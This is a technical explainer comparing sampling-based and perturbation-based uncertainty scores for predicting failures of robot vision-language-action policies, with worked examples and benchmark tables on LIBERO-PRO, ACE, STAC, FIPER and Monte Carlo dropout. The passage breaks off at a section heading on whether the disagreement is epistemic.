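# Sampling-based and perturbation-based uncertainty in deep policies: when each tracks real failures

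## What are the two signals, and what are they meant to detect?

In robotics and machine learning, a policy is a trained network that maps an observation, and often an instruction, to an action. It returns an action for any observation, even one unlike anything in its training data, with no indication of how reliable the action is. Sampling-based and perturbation-based uncertainty are two ways to compute a warning score from such a network without retraining it. Both run the network several times on one observation and measure how much the resulting actions differ, but they change different things between runs.

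Suppose a robot arm's observation consists of a camera image of a bowl and a plate, the arm's joint angles, and the instruction to put the bowl on the plate. To compute the sampling score, an engineer keeps the network fixed and draws five actions from it, each starting from fresh random numbers. The score is the spread of these actions, which is small if all five send the gripper to the same spot on the bowl's rim and large if two go left, two go right and one stops short. To compute the perturbation score, the engineer keeps the random numbers fixed and runs the original network and four slightly disturbed copies. The score is how much their actions differ. The disturbance can be activation noise (random numbers added to the network's hidden activations) or a weight perturbation (a small random matrix added to selected weights).

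Lee and Har (2026) make the most direct comparison of the two signals so far in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, where they test both on the same robot policy. They perturb activations in the first version, from June 2026, and weights in the revision, where they call the method perturbation-based failure detection (PFD). In the revision, they report that the perturbation score separates failed from successful attempts better than the sampling score does, and they attribute this to the two scores measuring different kinds of uncertainty. The ranking could be right even if that explanation is wrong, so it helps to consider them separately.

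### Policies, chunks and action heads

Nearly all the evidence concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies built on a network already trained on images and text. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training, in which people demonstrate tasks and the policy learns to assign higher probability to the demonstrated actions, given what the robot saw and the instruction it had. This imitation training constrains the policy only in the demonstrated situations and, one hopes, in similar ones.

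A VLA has a backbone, which encodes the images and instruction, and an action head, which turns the encoding into movement. Lee and Har's main experiments use a policy called π0.5. Its backbone is PaliGemma, with 3 billion parameters, and its head is a smaller 18-layer network, according to the architecture notes in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026). Each action is seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for turning it, and one for opening and closing it. Each time the policy is called, it predicts an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. In Lee and Har's simulations, a chunk holds ten actions, and the arm carries out all ten before the policy receives another image. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, which takes many calls and ends in success or failure.

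Whether a policy can be sampled depends on the design of its action head. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) compares three designs on one backbone, the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA. The original head works token by token, like a language model. It divides the range of each of the action's seven numbers into 256 bins, computes a probability for every bin, and picks one. Drawing again from the same probabilities can give a different action. A regression head maps the encoding directly to seven continuous numbers per step and returns only one possible chunk per observation, so five draws would be identical. A diffusion head starts from random noise and removes it gradually, in 50 denoising steps in this study, and different starting noise can lead to a different action.

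Flow matching, the design in π0.5, is a relative of diffusion. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, set out the procedure for the predecessor model. During training, the network sees demonstrated chunks mixed with random noise in varying proportions and learns a velocity field, that is, the direction in which to push a noisy chunk so that it becomes a plausible one. At run time the head draws a chunk of pure noise and takes ten small steps along the field:

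next chunk = current chunk + 0.1 × predicted velocity

For a given observation, a flow-matching policy's actions vary only because of the starting noise, since every step after that first draw is deterministic. Uncertainty can be read directly from a token head's bin probabilities, but a flow-matching head never computes the probability of the action it produces.

Perturbation has no such requirement, since every head depends on weights that an engineer can disturb. Regression heads are competitive with other designs. OpenVLA-OFT, a regression policy from Kim and colleagues, reached an average success rate of 97.1% on a standard simulated benchmark, against 94.2% for π0 and 76.5% for the original token-by-token OpenVLA. Of the two scores, only the perturbation score is available for a policy like that.

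### Aleatoric, epistemic, and the claim that ties them to the signals

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variety or noise in the data. Suppose some demonstrators gripped the bowl by its left rim and some by its right. Both grips work, and more demonstrations would not make the next demonstrator's choice predictable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. If no demonstration showed a bowl of this shape, the training data hardly constrain what the policy does with it, and a few relevant demonstrations would reduce the uncertainty.

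The standard way to make this exact treats the network's parameters as uncertain too. Many settings of the parameters would fit the training data about equally well, and the posterior distribution weights each setting by how plausible the data leave it. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split the variance of a prediction with the law of total variance:

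Var(a) = E[Var(a | parameters)] + Var(E[a | parameters])

Here a is the action for one fixed observation, and the outer E and Var are taken over the posterior for the policy's parameters. The first term, the aleatoric part, is the spread that remains once the parameters are known, averaged over their plausible settings. The second term, the epistemic part, is how much the mean action varies across those settings.

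For example, suppose a is the gripper's sideways movement in centimetres and two parameter settings are equally plausible. Under the first, the policy moves −2 or +2 with equal chance, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 4. Under the second, it moves +1 or +5 with equal chance, so its mean is 3 and its variance is 4. The average variance is 4 and the variance of the two means is 2.25. These add up to 6.25, which is the variance of all four movements pooled together.

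Sampling is usually said to estimate the first term, because it varies the noise while holding the parameters fixed, and perturbation to estimate the second, because it varies the parameters while holding the noise fixed. Lee and Har argue this way, and add that the second term is the one to use for catching failures in unfamiliar conditions.

Neither score exactly matches the term it stands for in the formula, though. Sampling gives the variance only at the parameter setting that training produced, without averaging over other plausible settings. The perturbed copies come from random matrices whose size the experimenter picks, not from the posterior. And because every copy starts from the same noise, the score compares single actions, while the formula compares means. In the example above, if the noise sends both settings to their left-hand option (−2 and +1), the variance is 2.25, which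 matches the formula. But if the change of parameters also moves the second setting to its right-hand option, the score is the variance of −2 and +5, which is 12.25, and most of that comes from the two-way choice that the formula counts as aleatoric.

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that estimates of the two terms usually rely on posterior samples, which may be unavailable or require too much computation. Lee and Har accept that exact inference is infeasible for their 3-billion-parameter model, so they perturb the network by hand instead. Depeweg and colleagues tested the split on toy problems, using networks with two hidden layers of 20 units. Their epistemic term identified the regions where new data would be most informative, while total uncertainty did not. Even in these small networks, the split depended on how the posterior was approximated,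 and only one setting agreed with the most exact method available. Perturbing a much larger network by hand may therefore also give an unreliable split.

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" may not name two clearly defined quantities. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use them for too many different things. According to the paper, which discusses the textbook decomposition with entropy in place of variance, the terms of that decomposition only estimate what more data would or would not remove when data is finite, and the error can be large. The paper also criticizes as misleading the common claim that aleatoric uncertainty stays flat away from the training data while epistemic uncertainty rises. The action head learns its spread during training, and that spread is not guaranteed to stay the same on an unfamiliar input.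 A sampling score may well rise under distribution shift for reasons that have little to do with real variety in the task.

Two further papers question the definition of "epistemic". *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a learner with only two possible models left, which contradict each other with full certainty. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by the models' disagreement, but near zero if measured by how many models remain possible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that disagreement between parameter settings can differ completely from the uncertainty that more data removes. In its construction, the disagreement stays at its full value however much data of the usual kind arrives, yet one observation from a different source would remove it. Similarly, giving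 a robot more demonstrations with the plate always in the same place would not settle what to do when the plate moves.

Sampling and perturbation are both rough approximations, so the claim that each measures a different one of the two kinds of uncertainty is a hypothesis. Rollouts can test the practical question of whether either number rises when the robot is about to fail, but not whether each number is labeled with the right kind of uncertainty.

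### LIBERO and its shifted versions

Most of those tests use LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated robot-arm tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots transfer skills from one task to the next. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations. The simulator counts a task as a success when all its goal conditions are true, for example that the bowl is on the plate. Three suites of ten tasks vary one thing each: where the objects are (Spatial), which object to pick up (Object), and what to do with the same objects (Goal). The fourth commonly used suite, called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10, has ten longer tasks.

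As a test of generalisation LIBERO is weak. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks repeat the training tasks with the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals, and that only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. A policy can score above 90% by replaying what it memorised. Their extension changes the tasks on purpose. (They call the changes perturbations; "shift" avoids confusion with perturbing the network.) Lee and Har use three of the five types:

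- Position shifts move the objects and change their arrangement.
- Environment shifts change the visual surroundings, such as background and lighting.
- Object shifts change an object's colour, texture or size, while it remains the same kind of thing.

The other two types reword the instruction or alter the task itself.

Position does the most damage. Zhou and colleagues moved the target object step by step and found that OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero success once the displacement passed 0.2 units; π0.5 held out to roughly 0.4. Their abstract speaks of performance collapsing to 0.0%, which is true of some policies under some shifts and should not stand for the whole benchmark. In the revised Lee and Har paper, π0.5 succeeded at these rates, over 500 rollouts in each cell:

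| Suite | Position shift | Environment shift | Object shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 43.8% | 42.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 21.0% | 75.8% | 93.6% |
| Goal | 32.8% | 51.6% | 84.8% |
| LIBERO-10 | 11.0% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

The names collide a little. The Object suite under a position shift has familiar objects in new places.

### An unfamiliar input, an uncertain action and a failed task

An unfamiliar scene, an uncertain policy and a failure are distinct, and an unfamiliar scene does not necessarily lead to failure. In the top right cell of the table, the objects look different from those in training, yet the policy succeeded in 97.8% of rollouts. A detector that predicted failure whenever it saw an unfamiliar object would be wrong in nearly all of these rollouts.

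Uncertain actions are also only loosely linked to failure. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) observe in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that a policy trained on varied demonstrations can produce very different actions for one observation in the middle of a successful rollout, because it may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Variance is high in this case even though the choice is harmless. They replace variance with action-chunk entropy (ACE), a sampling score that in effect counts the distinct places the sampled actions lead to, and they raise an alarm only when, over several consecutive calls, the observations look unfamiliar and the actions look uncertain.

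A policy can also fail without any sign of hesitation. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the policy still reached for the usual spot and closed the gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, it performed nearly the same motion as before. They did not measure the spread of the actions, so we can only guess how either score would have behaved. But if every draw repeats the same memorised motion, the sampling score will be low even though the rollout fails. This case is the most important test of the perturbation score. A small change to the weights may disrupt a memorised motion that barely varies from draw to draw, but the motion could equally be so deeply ingrained that the change has no effect.

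### From step scores to one number per rollout

A rollout contains many policy calls, each with its own score, but it succeeds or fails as a whole. The revised Lee and Har paper therefore combines the call scores into one rollout score, using the same procedure for every method it compares. At each call, it takes five chunks of ten actions, with seven numbers per action. It computes the variance across the five chunks for each of the 70 numbers in a chunk, and the average of those variances is the call's score. It then averages the scores of the latest five calls, which damps brief spikes. For example, scores of 1, 1, 6, 1, 1 average to 2, while a steady run of 3s averages to 3, so persistent moderate disagreement ranks above a single spike. The rollout's score is the maximum this moving average reaches. Because that maximum can only stay level or rise as an attempt goes on, longer attempts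 have more chances at a high score.

To compare methods, Lee and Har then compute the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. For example, if two failed rollouts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two successful ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the failure has the higher score in three of the four failure-success pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. A score that ranked every failure above every success would give 1, and a random score would give 0.5.

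AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying all four scores by a hundred would leave it at 0.75, so it can be used to compare sampling and perturbation even though they produce numbers on different scales. For the same reason, a high AUROC does not give the score at which an operator should stop the robot. That requires a separate alarm level, such as a conformal threshold, set from successful rollouts to limit false alarms.

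AUROC can also fall below 0.5, which means that successes tend to have higher scores than failures. One method in the revised Lee and Har comparison measures unfamiliarity instead of disagreement between actions. It takes the network's last-layer encoding of the predicted action chunk and computes its distance to clusters of such encodings from successful rollouts under familiar conditions. Its AUROC was 0.948 on the Spatial suite with changed surroundings but 0.362 on LIBERO-10 with changed objects, where successful rollouts tended to be farther from the clusters than failed ones.

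## How does sampling actions measure uncertainty?

Lee and Har compute the sampling score for one call of π0.5 by drawing K chunks of noise independently from a standard normal distribution, with K = 5 in their main tests. They run the unchanged policy from each noise chunk on the same observation, then average the variance across the K resulting action chunks.

If a chunk has H steps and each step has d numbers, the score for one call is

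u = 1/(H·d) × Σₕ Σⱼ Varₖ[a(k, h, j)]

where a(k, h, j) is the j-th number of the h-th action in the k-th chunk.

The draws differ only in what happens inside the action head, so the backbone can encode the images and instruction once, and all K chunks can start from the stored result. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) does this and uses the spread to decide when a policy needs a closer crop of the camera image. The shared encoding also limits which errors sampling can detect. If the backbone encodes the bowl as five centimetres too far left, all K chunks start from that error, and they spread out only if the head happens to return varied actions for that encoding.

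Engineers also have to choose which numbers enter the average. Lee and Har use all seven over the whole chunk. *Look Where It Matters* keeps only the three that move the gripper through space, and only for the actions the robot will carry out before the next call. The choice can matter a lot. Suppose every number runs from −1 to 1, and at some step three of five chunks close the gripper (+1) while two keep it open (−1). The variance of that one number is 0.96. If the other six numbers each vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, their variances add up to 0.06, so a small disagreement about when to close the gripper accounts for most of the total variance.

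Five draws can miss a policy's split between two actions. If a policy takes the left and the right grip equally often, all five draws land on the same side in one call out of 16 (2 × 0.5⁵), and that call's score is close to zero. If it takes the left grip 80% of the time, this happens in about one call out of three. But the number of draws hardly mattered for ranking whole rollouts in Lee and Har's revised tests. The sampling score's average AUROC was 0.806 with two draws and 0.814 with five, probably because a rollout contains many calls and a spread missed in one call can show up in the next.

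*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) examines why samples spread in a toy flow policy with two-dimensional actions. When the next action is clear, the paths from noise to action run almost straight and end in a tight cluster. The velocity field loses this simple shape when the observation fits several actions, and also when the observation is unfamiliar and the network has to extrapolate. Either can cause a wide spread, which is another reason not to treat the sampling score as a pure measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

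The sampling score also covers actions the robot will never take. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) contrasts this total spread with a local measure of how strongly the velocity field pulls neighbouring paths together along a single path from noise to action. In the bowl example, a path that has almost reached the left grip may have little local uncertainty, but the sampling score still includes the right grip.

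### Regression and token policies

A regression policy such as OpenVLA-OFT gives no useful sampling score, because training discards the variation among demonstrations. Suppose half the demonstrators moved 10 cm to the left and half moved 10 cm to the right. A head that minimises squared error would learn to predict the average sideways movement, 0 cm, which it would also predict if every demonstrator had gone straight ahead. The variance across repeated calls is zero for every observation, so every comparison between a failure and a success is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Adding random noise to the output would create a spread, but it would only reflect how much noise was added.

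Token-by-token policies need no repeated draws, because they compute the probabilities anyway. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, use the original OpenVLA and take the entropy over the 256 bins of each of the seven action numbers:

entropy = −Σ p(bin) × log p(bin)

Token entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0 if one bin has all the probability and about 5.5 if all 256 bins are equally likely. It ignores how far apart the bins are. A 50–50 split between two neighbouring bins gives 0.69, and so does a 50–50 split between the far left and the far right, although choosing between neighbouring bins makes almost no difference to the movement.

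A common way to get one number per rollout from token entropy, borrowed from language models, is to average it over the whole rollout. Suppose a failed rollout has an entropy of 1 for 470 steps and 4 for the 30 steps in which the gripper misses the object. Its mean is 1.18, so a successful rollout with a steady entropy of 1.2 looks riskier. Taking the highest average over any 30-step window instead gives the failed rollout a score of 4 and the successful one 1.2.

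Tang and colleagues call this the averaging trap. They tested several rollout scores on the four standard LIBERO suites, without the added shifts. OpenVLA succeeded in 54% to 80% of rollouts there, so the test had plenty of ordinary failures. The AUROCs were:

| Rollout score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Highest window average | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
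| The same, with steps weighted by reversals of direction | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| The same, with tuned weights for the seven numbers | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

On the long tasks of LIBERO-10, mean entropy did slightly worse than chance, and the window alone raised the AUROC by 0.23. Keeping only the highest-entropy step did worse than the mean, because successful rollouts also have brief, harmless spikes. On LIBERO-10, the best windows were 50 to 90 steps long, or roughly 2.5 to 4.5 seconds.

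I find the evidence for the last two rows harder to read.

The reversal weighting is based on the idea that shaky motion precedes failure, so it is meant to count a step's entropy more heavily when an action number has just changed sign. But when this weight was tuned for each suite, it came out at 0.95 for Spatial and LIBERO-10 and at 0.05 for Object and Goal, where steady steps then counted 19 times as much as shaky ones. The tuning also requires labelled failures, since it maximises AUROC on half of the rollouts before the test on the other half, and it made the result on Goal worse. The gripper's opening and closing received the maximum weight in all four suites.

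### Variance against entropy

For policies with continuous actions, Römer and colleagues object to variance as a measure of spread. Take two sets of five sampled sideways positions, in centimetres:

| Samples | Variance | Entropy with 1 cm bins |
|---|---|---|
| −10, −10.2, 10, 9.9, 10.1 | 97 | 0.67 |
| −4, −1, 0, 2, 5 | 9 | 1.61 |

The first set has two clear options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right, while the second has none. The first set is far more uncertain by variance, which measures distance from the average position, because the average here lies near the obstacle, where no sample goes. Entropy depends only on how the samples divide among bins. The first set fills two bins with shares of 2/5 and 3/5, which gives −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln 0.6 = 0.67. The second fills five bins with one sample each, which gives a higher entropy of ln 5 = 1.61.

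Action-chunk entropy (ACE) applies this idea to whole chunks. At each call, the policy generates a batch of chunks, and ACE converts them into predicted gripper positions. For each future step, it lays a grid over the sampled positions, starting from the lowest sample on each axis. The cell size is a fixed fraction of the range of actions in successful calibration rollouts. ACE then computes entropy from the share of samples in each cell and sums the entropies over all steps. Römer and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which changes the two values in the table to 0.97 and 2.32 bits but keeps their order.

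Treating the steps separately keeps the calculation feasible. With ten bins per axis, the positions at one step fall into 1,000 cells, while a joint grid over a 16-step chunk would have 10⁴⁸, far too many to fill by sampling. But this means ACE does not measure whether the samples form consistent paths. If half the samples are on the left and half on the right at two successive steps, the score is the same whether every path stays on its side or every path switches sides.

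Binning has two other weaknesses that the example doesn't show. First, the result depends on where the bins begin. If they began at whole centimetres instead of at the lowest sample, −10.2 and −10 would fall into different bins, as would 9.9 and 10, and the entropy of the first set would double to 1.33. Second, entropy stops rising once every sample has its own bin. Samples at −40, −10, 0, 20 and 50 cm have the same entropy as the second set, although they are ten times as far apart. Variance distinguishes the two sets, which is useful because a robot arm that might go anywhere within 90 cm is arguably a more serious problem than one that might go anywhere within 9 cm.

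ACE still counts some harmless choices as uncertainty. In one task from Römer and colleagues, a robot stacks three blocks, which it can do in six orders. If the policy's samples were split evenly among six options, with each option in its own cell, the entropy would be 2.58 bits. That is higher than the 2 bits for a policy whose samples scatter evenly over four neighbouring cells. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that when the demonstrations vary a lot, ACE is high even in successful rollouts, so the alarm threshold has to be high too and the detector misses more failures.

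ACE uses only positions. If all samples reach the same spot but differ on when to close the gripper, the score is zero. Römer and colleagues report that adding the gripper's orientation brought no improvement, but the weights that Tang and colleagues found for token entropy suggest that opening and closing can be informative.

### Comparing one plan with the next

An earlier method, statistical measures of temporal action consistency (STAC), avoids the problem of harmless variety by comparing samples across time. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for diffusion policies. STAC works with policies that predict more actions than they carry out. Suppose a policy predicts 16 actions, the robot executes the first 8, and the policy then predicts 16 more from a new image. The last 8 actions of the first prediction and the first 8 of the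 second cover the same time steps.

Two single plans may differ by chance, so STAC samples a batch of action chunks at each call and measures the distance between the distributions of batches from consecutive calls. If half the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right at both calls, the distance is close to zero despite the high variance. If most samples go left at the first call and right at the second, the distance is large. STAC adds up these distances over the rollout and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a level that few successful calibration rollouts reach.

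Agia and colleagues compared STAC with the variance of the sampled actions, and variance failed in two different ways. In PushT, where the policy pushes a T-shaped block into a target position from any direction, variance was high in both successes and failures. STAC was the only method there with a balanced accuracy above 90% (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged). In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, variance was too low and caught only 26% of failures, while the best version of STAC caught 99%. Both raised few false alarms. The gap was smaller on a real robot that pushes a chair, where STAC caught eight of ten failures and variance caught six.

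STAC caught only 44% of failures in which the policy stuck to a consistent plan, for example by steadily moving to the wrong place. Agia and colleagues therefore also used a vision-language model to assess from a video of the rollout whether the task was progressing.

Römer and colleagues point out that STAC can also make the opposite error, a false alarm. Before the arm reaches an obstacle, half the sampled actions may go left around it and half right. Once the arm has moved a little to the left, nearly all of them go left. The two batches now differ sharply, so STAC's score jumps, although the policy has only settled on one of two good options.

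STAC also needs consecutive predictions to overlap. If a policy predicts h actions and the robot executes k of them before the next prediction, h − k actions overlap, so there is nothing to compare when k equals h. Lee and Har's robots execute every chunk in full (ten actions for π0.5 in simulation, eight for OpenVLA-OFT and sixteen on the real arm). To use STAC there, an engineer would have to cut each chunk short and call the policy more often, which takes more time and may change how the robot behaves.

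### The FIPER tests

Römer and colleagues' method, FIPER (Failure Prediction at Runtime), combines ACE with a check for unfamiliar observations. The check uses two extra networks that both receive the policy's encoding of the observation. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on successful rollouts to reproduce the first one's outputs. The check's score is the second network's error, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations. FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent calls and predicts failure only when both sums exceed their own thresholds.

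They tested it on three simulated tasks (pushing blocks into boxes, stacking blocks and PushT) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). To provoke failures, they changed things like block sizes, target positions and the starting position of the rope. The alarm levels came from 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The balanced accuracies were:

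| Task | Policy type | Samples per call | Test rollouts | ACE alone | STAC | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Flow matching | 32 | 400 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | Flow matching | 32 | 800 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| PushT | Diffusion | 256 | 300 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel | Diffusion | 30 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| PushChair | Diffusion | 256 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
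| Average | | | | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

ACE still outperforms STAC in the larger tests. Its lead is clearest in sorting and stacking, where the robot has several good options. This fits the explanation that STAC misclassifies settling on an option as erratic behaviour. FIPER's lead over ACE alone is less certain. The two are practically equal in the three simulated tasks, which total 1,500 rollouts. Almost all of the difference in their averages comes from the chair task, which had only 20 rollouts, so a single one can shift the accuracy by about 0.05.

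On PushT, STAC's balanced accuracy was above 0.90 in Agia and colleagues' tests but 0.71 in Römer and colleagues', even though Römer and colleagues used rollouts that Agia and colleagues had released. Differences in how the scores are summed may explain much of the drop. Agia and colleagues sum over the entire rollout, which makes failures easier to detect simply because they tend to last longer, whereas Römer and colleagues sum over the latest 15 calls. Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window length and type of alarm level by its results on the test tasks, so all the accuracies in the table are probably somewhat too high.

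They also checked whether both alarms should be necessary or whether one should be enough. The answer depended on how they set the alarm levels:

| Alarm level | Both required: failures caught | Both required: successes left alone | Either enough: failures caught | Either enough: successes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies over the rollout, no guarantee | 91% | 65% | 100% | 5% |
| Varies over the rollout, conformal | 72% | 84% | 98% | 18% |
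| Constant, conformal | 59% | 87% | 93% | 43% |

In every row, requiring both alarms gave higher balanced accuracy than requiring only one, but the gap shrank from 0.25 in the first row to 0.05 in the last. With the sensitive levels of the first row, a detector that needs only one alarm stops nearly every successful rollout. With the strict levels of the last row, it catches 93% of failures, compared with 59% when both alarms are required, so it may be the better choice if a failure could injure someone. When both are required, the first two rows tie at a balanced accuracy of 0.78, but the first row's levels catch more failures and interrupt about one successful rollout in three, compared with about one in six for the second row's. With the same type of level as in the first row, ACE alone catches about as many failures (92%) but interrupts 44% of successful rollouts, so the main benefit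 of also checking the observations is fewer false alarms.

All five policies are small networks, each trained for a single task, and none takes a language instruction. Römer and colleagues leave VLAs to future work. Lee and Har later adapted ACE to π0.5, where it ranked LIBERO-PRO rollouts somewhat better on average than plain variance. But they used only five samples per call, compared with 30 to 256 in the FIPER tests. Five samples can divide among cells in only seven ways, from all in one cell to each in its own, so the entropy at each step can take only seven values.

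## How does perturbing the network measure uncertainty?

An engineer computes a perturbation score by fixing the starting noise, changing the network slightly and measuring how much the action changes. The approach grew out of Monte Carlo dropout, which researchers developed for much smaller networks than today's VLAs.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at every training step, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. They run the trained network repeatedly on the same input, with different units switched off each time, and measure the prediction's uncertainty as the variance of the outputs plus a constant for noise in the data.

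Switching off a unit is equivalent to setting a column of a weight matrix to zero, so each run uses different weights. Gal and Ghahramani show that training with dropout and a penalty on large weights fits this collection of weight settings to the posterior of a Bayesian model called a deep Gaussian process. The thinned networks can stand in for plausible weight settings because training fitted them to the data. Gal and Ghahramani also trained networks on a record of atmospheric CO₂ and had them predict a value far beyond the end of the training data. Ordinary dropout and Monte Carlo dropout both gave implausible values, but Monte Carlo dropout also gave a wide uncertainty range.

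Hung, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective Visuomotor Control*, used the method in a robot policy, training it with dropout in its last layers to control a simulated arm that pushes, picks up and places objects. At every time step, they drew 50 actions with different units dropped, carried out the mean action and used the spread as the uncertainty. The arm slows down as it approaches an object, so its commands and their variance shrink, even if the directions differ. To correct for this, they split each movement command into a length and a direction and weighted the two separately. Lee and Har don't make this correction, so slow, delicate phases may count for little in both of their scores.

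In 800 test rollouts, Hung and colleagues found that the success rate fell as a rollout's peak uncertainty rose. They also used the uncertainty to trigger a recovery. The arm backs up to a recent position with low uncertainty, then continues with actions that a second network predicts will keep uncertainty low. With the larger of their two networks, success at picking and placing rose from 60% without dropout to 82% with dropout and recovery. Some of this gain has other causes. Dropout without recovery reached 69%, and replacing the recovery with a move to a random starting position reached 76%. With 100 test scenes, the difference between 76% and 82% could be chance.

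Lee and Har see limited use for Monte Carlo dropout in pretrained VLAs, because these models were trained without it. Removing units from such a network damages it, and Gal and Ghahramani's derivation does not cover this case. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, tested dropout on networks trained without it. They found that only a narrow range of dropout rates is useful, because high rates quickly make the predictions worse and low rates produce a spread far smaller than the actual errors. They correct the spread by multiplying the variance by a constant, the average ratio of squared error to variance on validation data. With this correction, injected dropout was competitive with ordinary Monte Carlo dropout on eight standard regression datasets and five crowd-counting benchmarks.

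Ranking rollouts by AUROC does not require this rescaling, so training without dropout is a bigger problem for reading the spread as an error in centimetres than for using it to rank failures.

### Lee and Har's two perturbations

In both versions of their paper, Lee and Har instead perturb the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block in each layer of the transformer backbone. The MLP computes a long vector of hidden activations, then multiplies it by a matrix, the down-projection, to return it to the layer's normal width.

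The first version, from June 2026, adds Gaussian noise to the MLP activations in the backbone and leaves the weights unchanged. The network replaces the activations h with h + ε, where ε is the noise vector, and computes an action from the result. Different noise vectors lead to different actions, and the disagreement among these actions is the uncertainty score.

In the revision, they leave the activations alone and add a random matrix to the weights of the down-projection:

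ΔW = (σ / √d_in) × A × Bᵀ

Here d_in is the number of inputs to the down-projection and σ sets the strength of the perturbation. A has one row per output and B has one row per input. Both have 64 columns, which Lee and Har fill with independent standard normal numbers. The product of the two matrices has a rank of at most 64, whereas the down-projections in π0.5 can have a rank of up to 2,048. The low rank saves memory. For a layer with 2,048 outputs and 16,384 inputs, A and B together contain 1.2 million numbers, while a full random matrix would contain 33.6 million.

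The full procedure for PFD, the revised method, is:

1. For each rollout, draw A and B for every selected layer of four copies of the policy, and keep these matrices until the rollout ends.
2. At each call, give the original policy and the four copies the same observation and the same starting noise.
3. Compute the variance across the five action chunks and average it over all steps and action numbers, exactly as for the sampling score.
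4. Carry out the original policy's chunk. The copies' actions never reach the robot.

K is five for both scores, but for PFD one of the five is the unperturbed policy. All five start from the same noise, so the score would be zero without the perturbation. A regression policy has no starting noise to fix, but the rest of the procedure is the same.

Lee and Har keep the matrices fixed so that each copy represents the same alternative model throughout the rollout. This matters less than it may seem, because the copies do not control the robot and the score at each call depends only on that call's disagreement. But if the four draws happen to perturb a sensitive part of the network, the scores are too high at every call, and a moving average over five calls does not remove the error. Drawing new matrices at each call would average out some of this error.

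According to the formula, the perturbation changes each output of the down-projection by a random amount with standard deviation σ × √64, or 8σ, times the root-mean-square activation. At σ = 0.6, the value for π0.5 in simulation, this is 4.8 times the typical activation, so the strength σ should not be read as a percentage. For comparison, a layer with weights of the common starting size, 1/√d_in, would produce outputs about as large as the typical activation, so the perturbation is not obviously small. Its effect depends on the size of the trained weights and on the rest of the signal passing through the network. Lee and Har describe the perturbed copies as remaining close to the original policy, but report no success rates for the copies.

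### Where the perturbation goes

In π0.5, Lee and Har perturb the down-projections in every transformer layer of the backbone except the first, which they leave unchanged to preserve the initial features. In OpenVLA-OFT, they perturb the two image encoders. In both models, they want to vary how the policy interprets the scene and see how this affects the action.

The two scores therefore cover different parts of π0.5. Sampling cannot reveal an error in the shared encoding, such as a bowl placed five centimetres too far left. PFD varies the encoding, so the perturbed copies may place the bowl in different positions, which would show that the encoding is unstable. If all the copies make the same error, PFD also misses it. PFD leaves the head's weights unchanged, so it does not vary what the head has learned to do with a correct encoding. In OpenVLA-OFT, PFD also does not vary how the instruction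 is processed, because that happens after the image encoders.

Hung and colleagues apply dropout only to the last layers of the policy, after the image network and the memory of earlier frames, so all 50 actions are based on the same interpretation of the scene.

*Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (Mi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested adding dropout or Gaussian noise at different layers of already trained networks that estimate depth from a photograph or sharpen a low-resolution image. Dropout usually worked best in intermediate layers, probably because they contain enough redundant information for the network to work with some units missing. The spread of the outputs tracked the errors best when the perturbation barely reduced accuracy. With Gaussian noise, the choice of layer mattered less and the strength of the noise mattered more. These results fit Lee and Har's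 decision to leave the first layer unperturbed, although image networks from 2019 are only a rough guide to a VLA.

### Is the disagreement epistemic?

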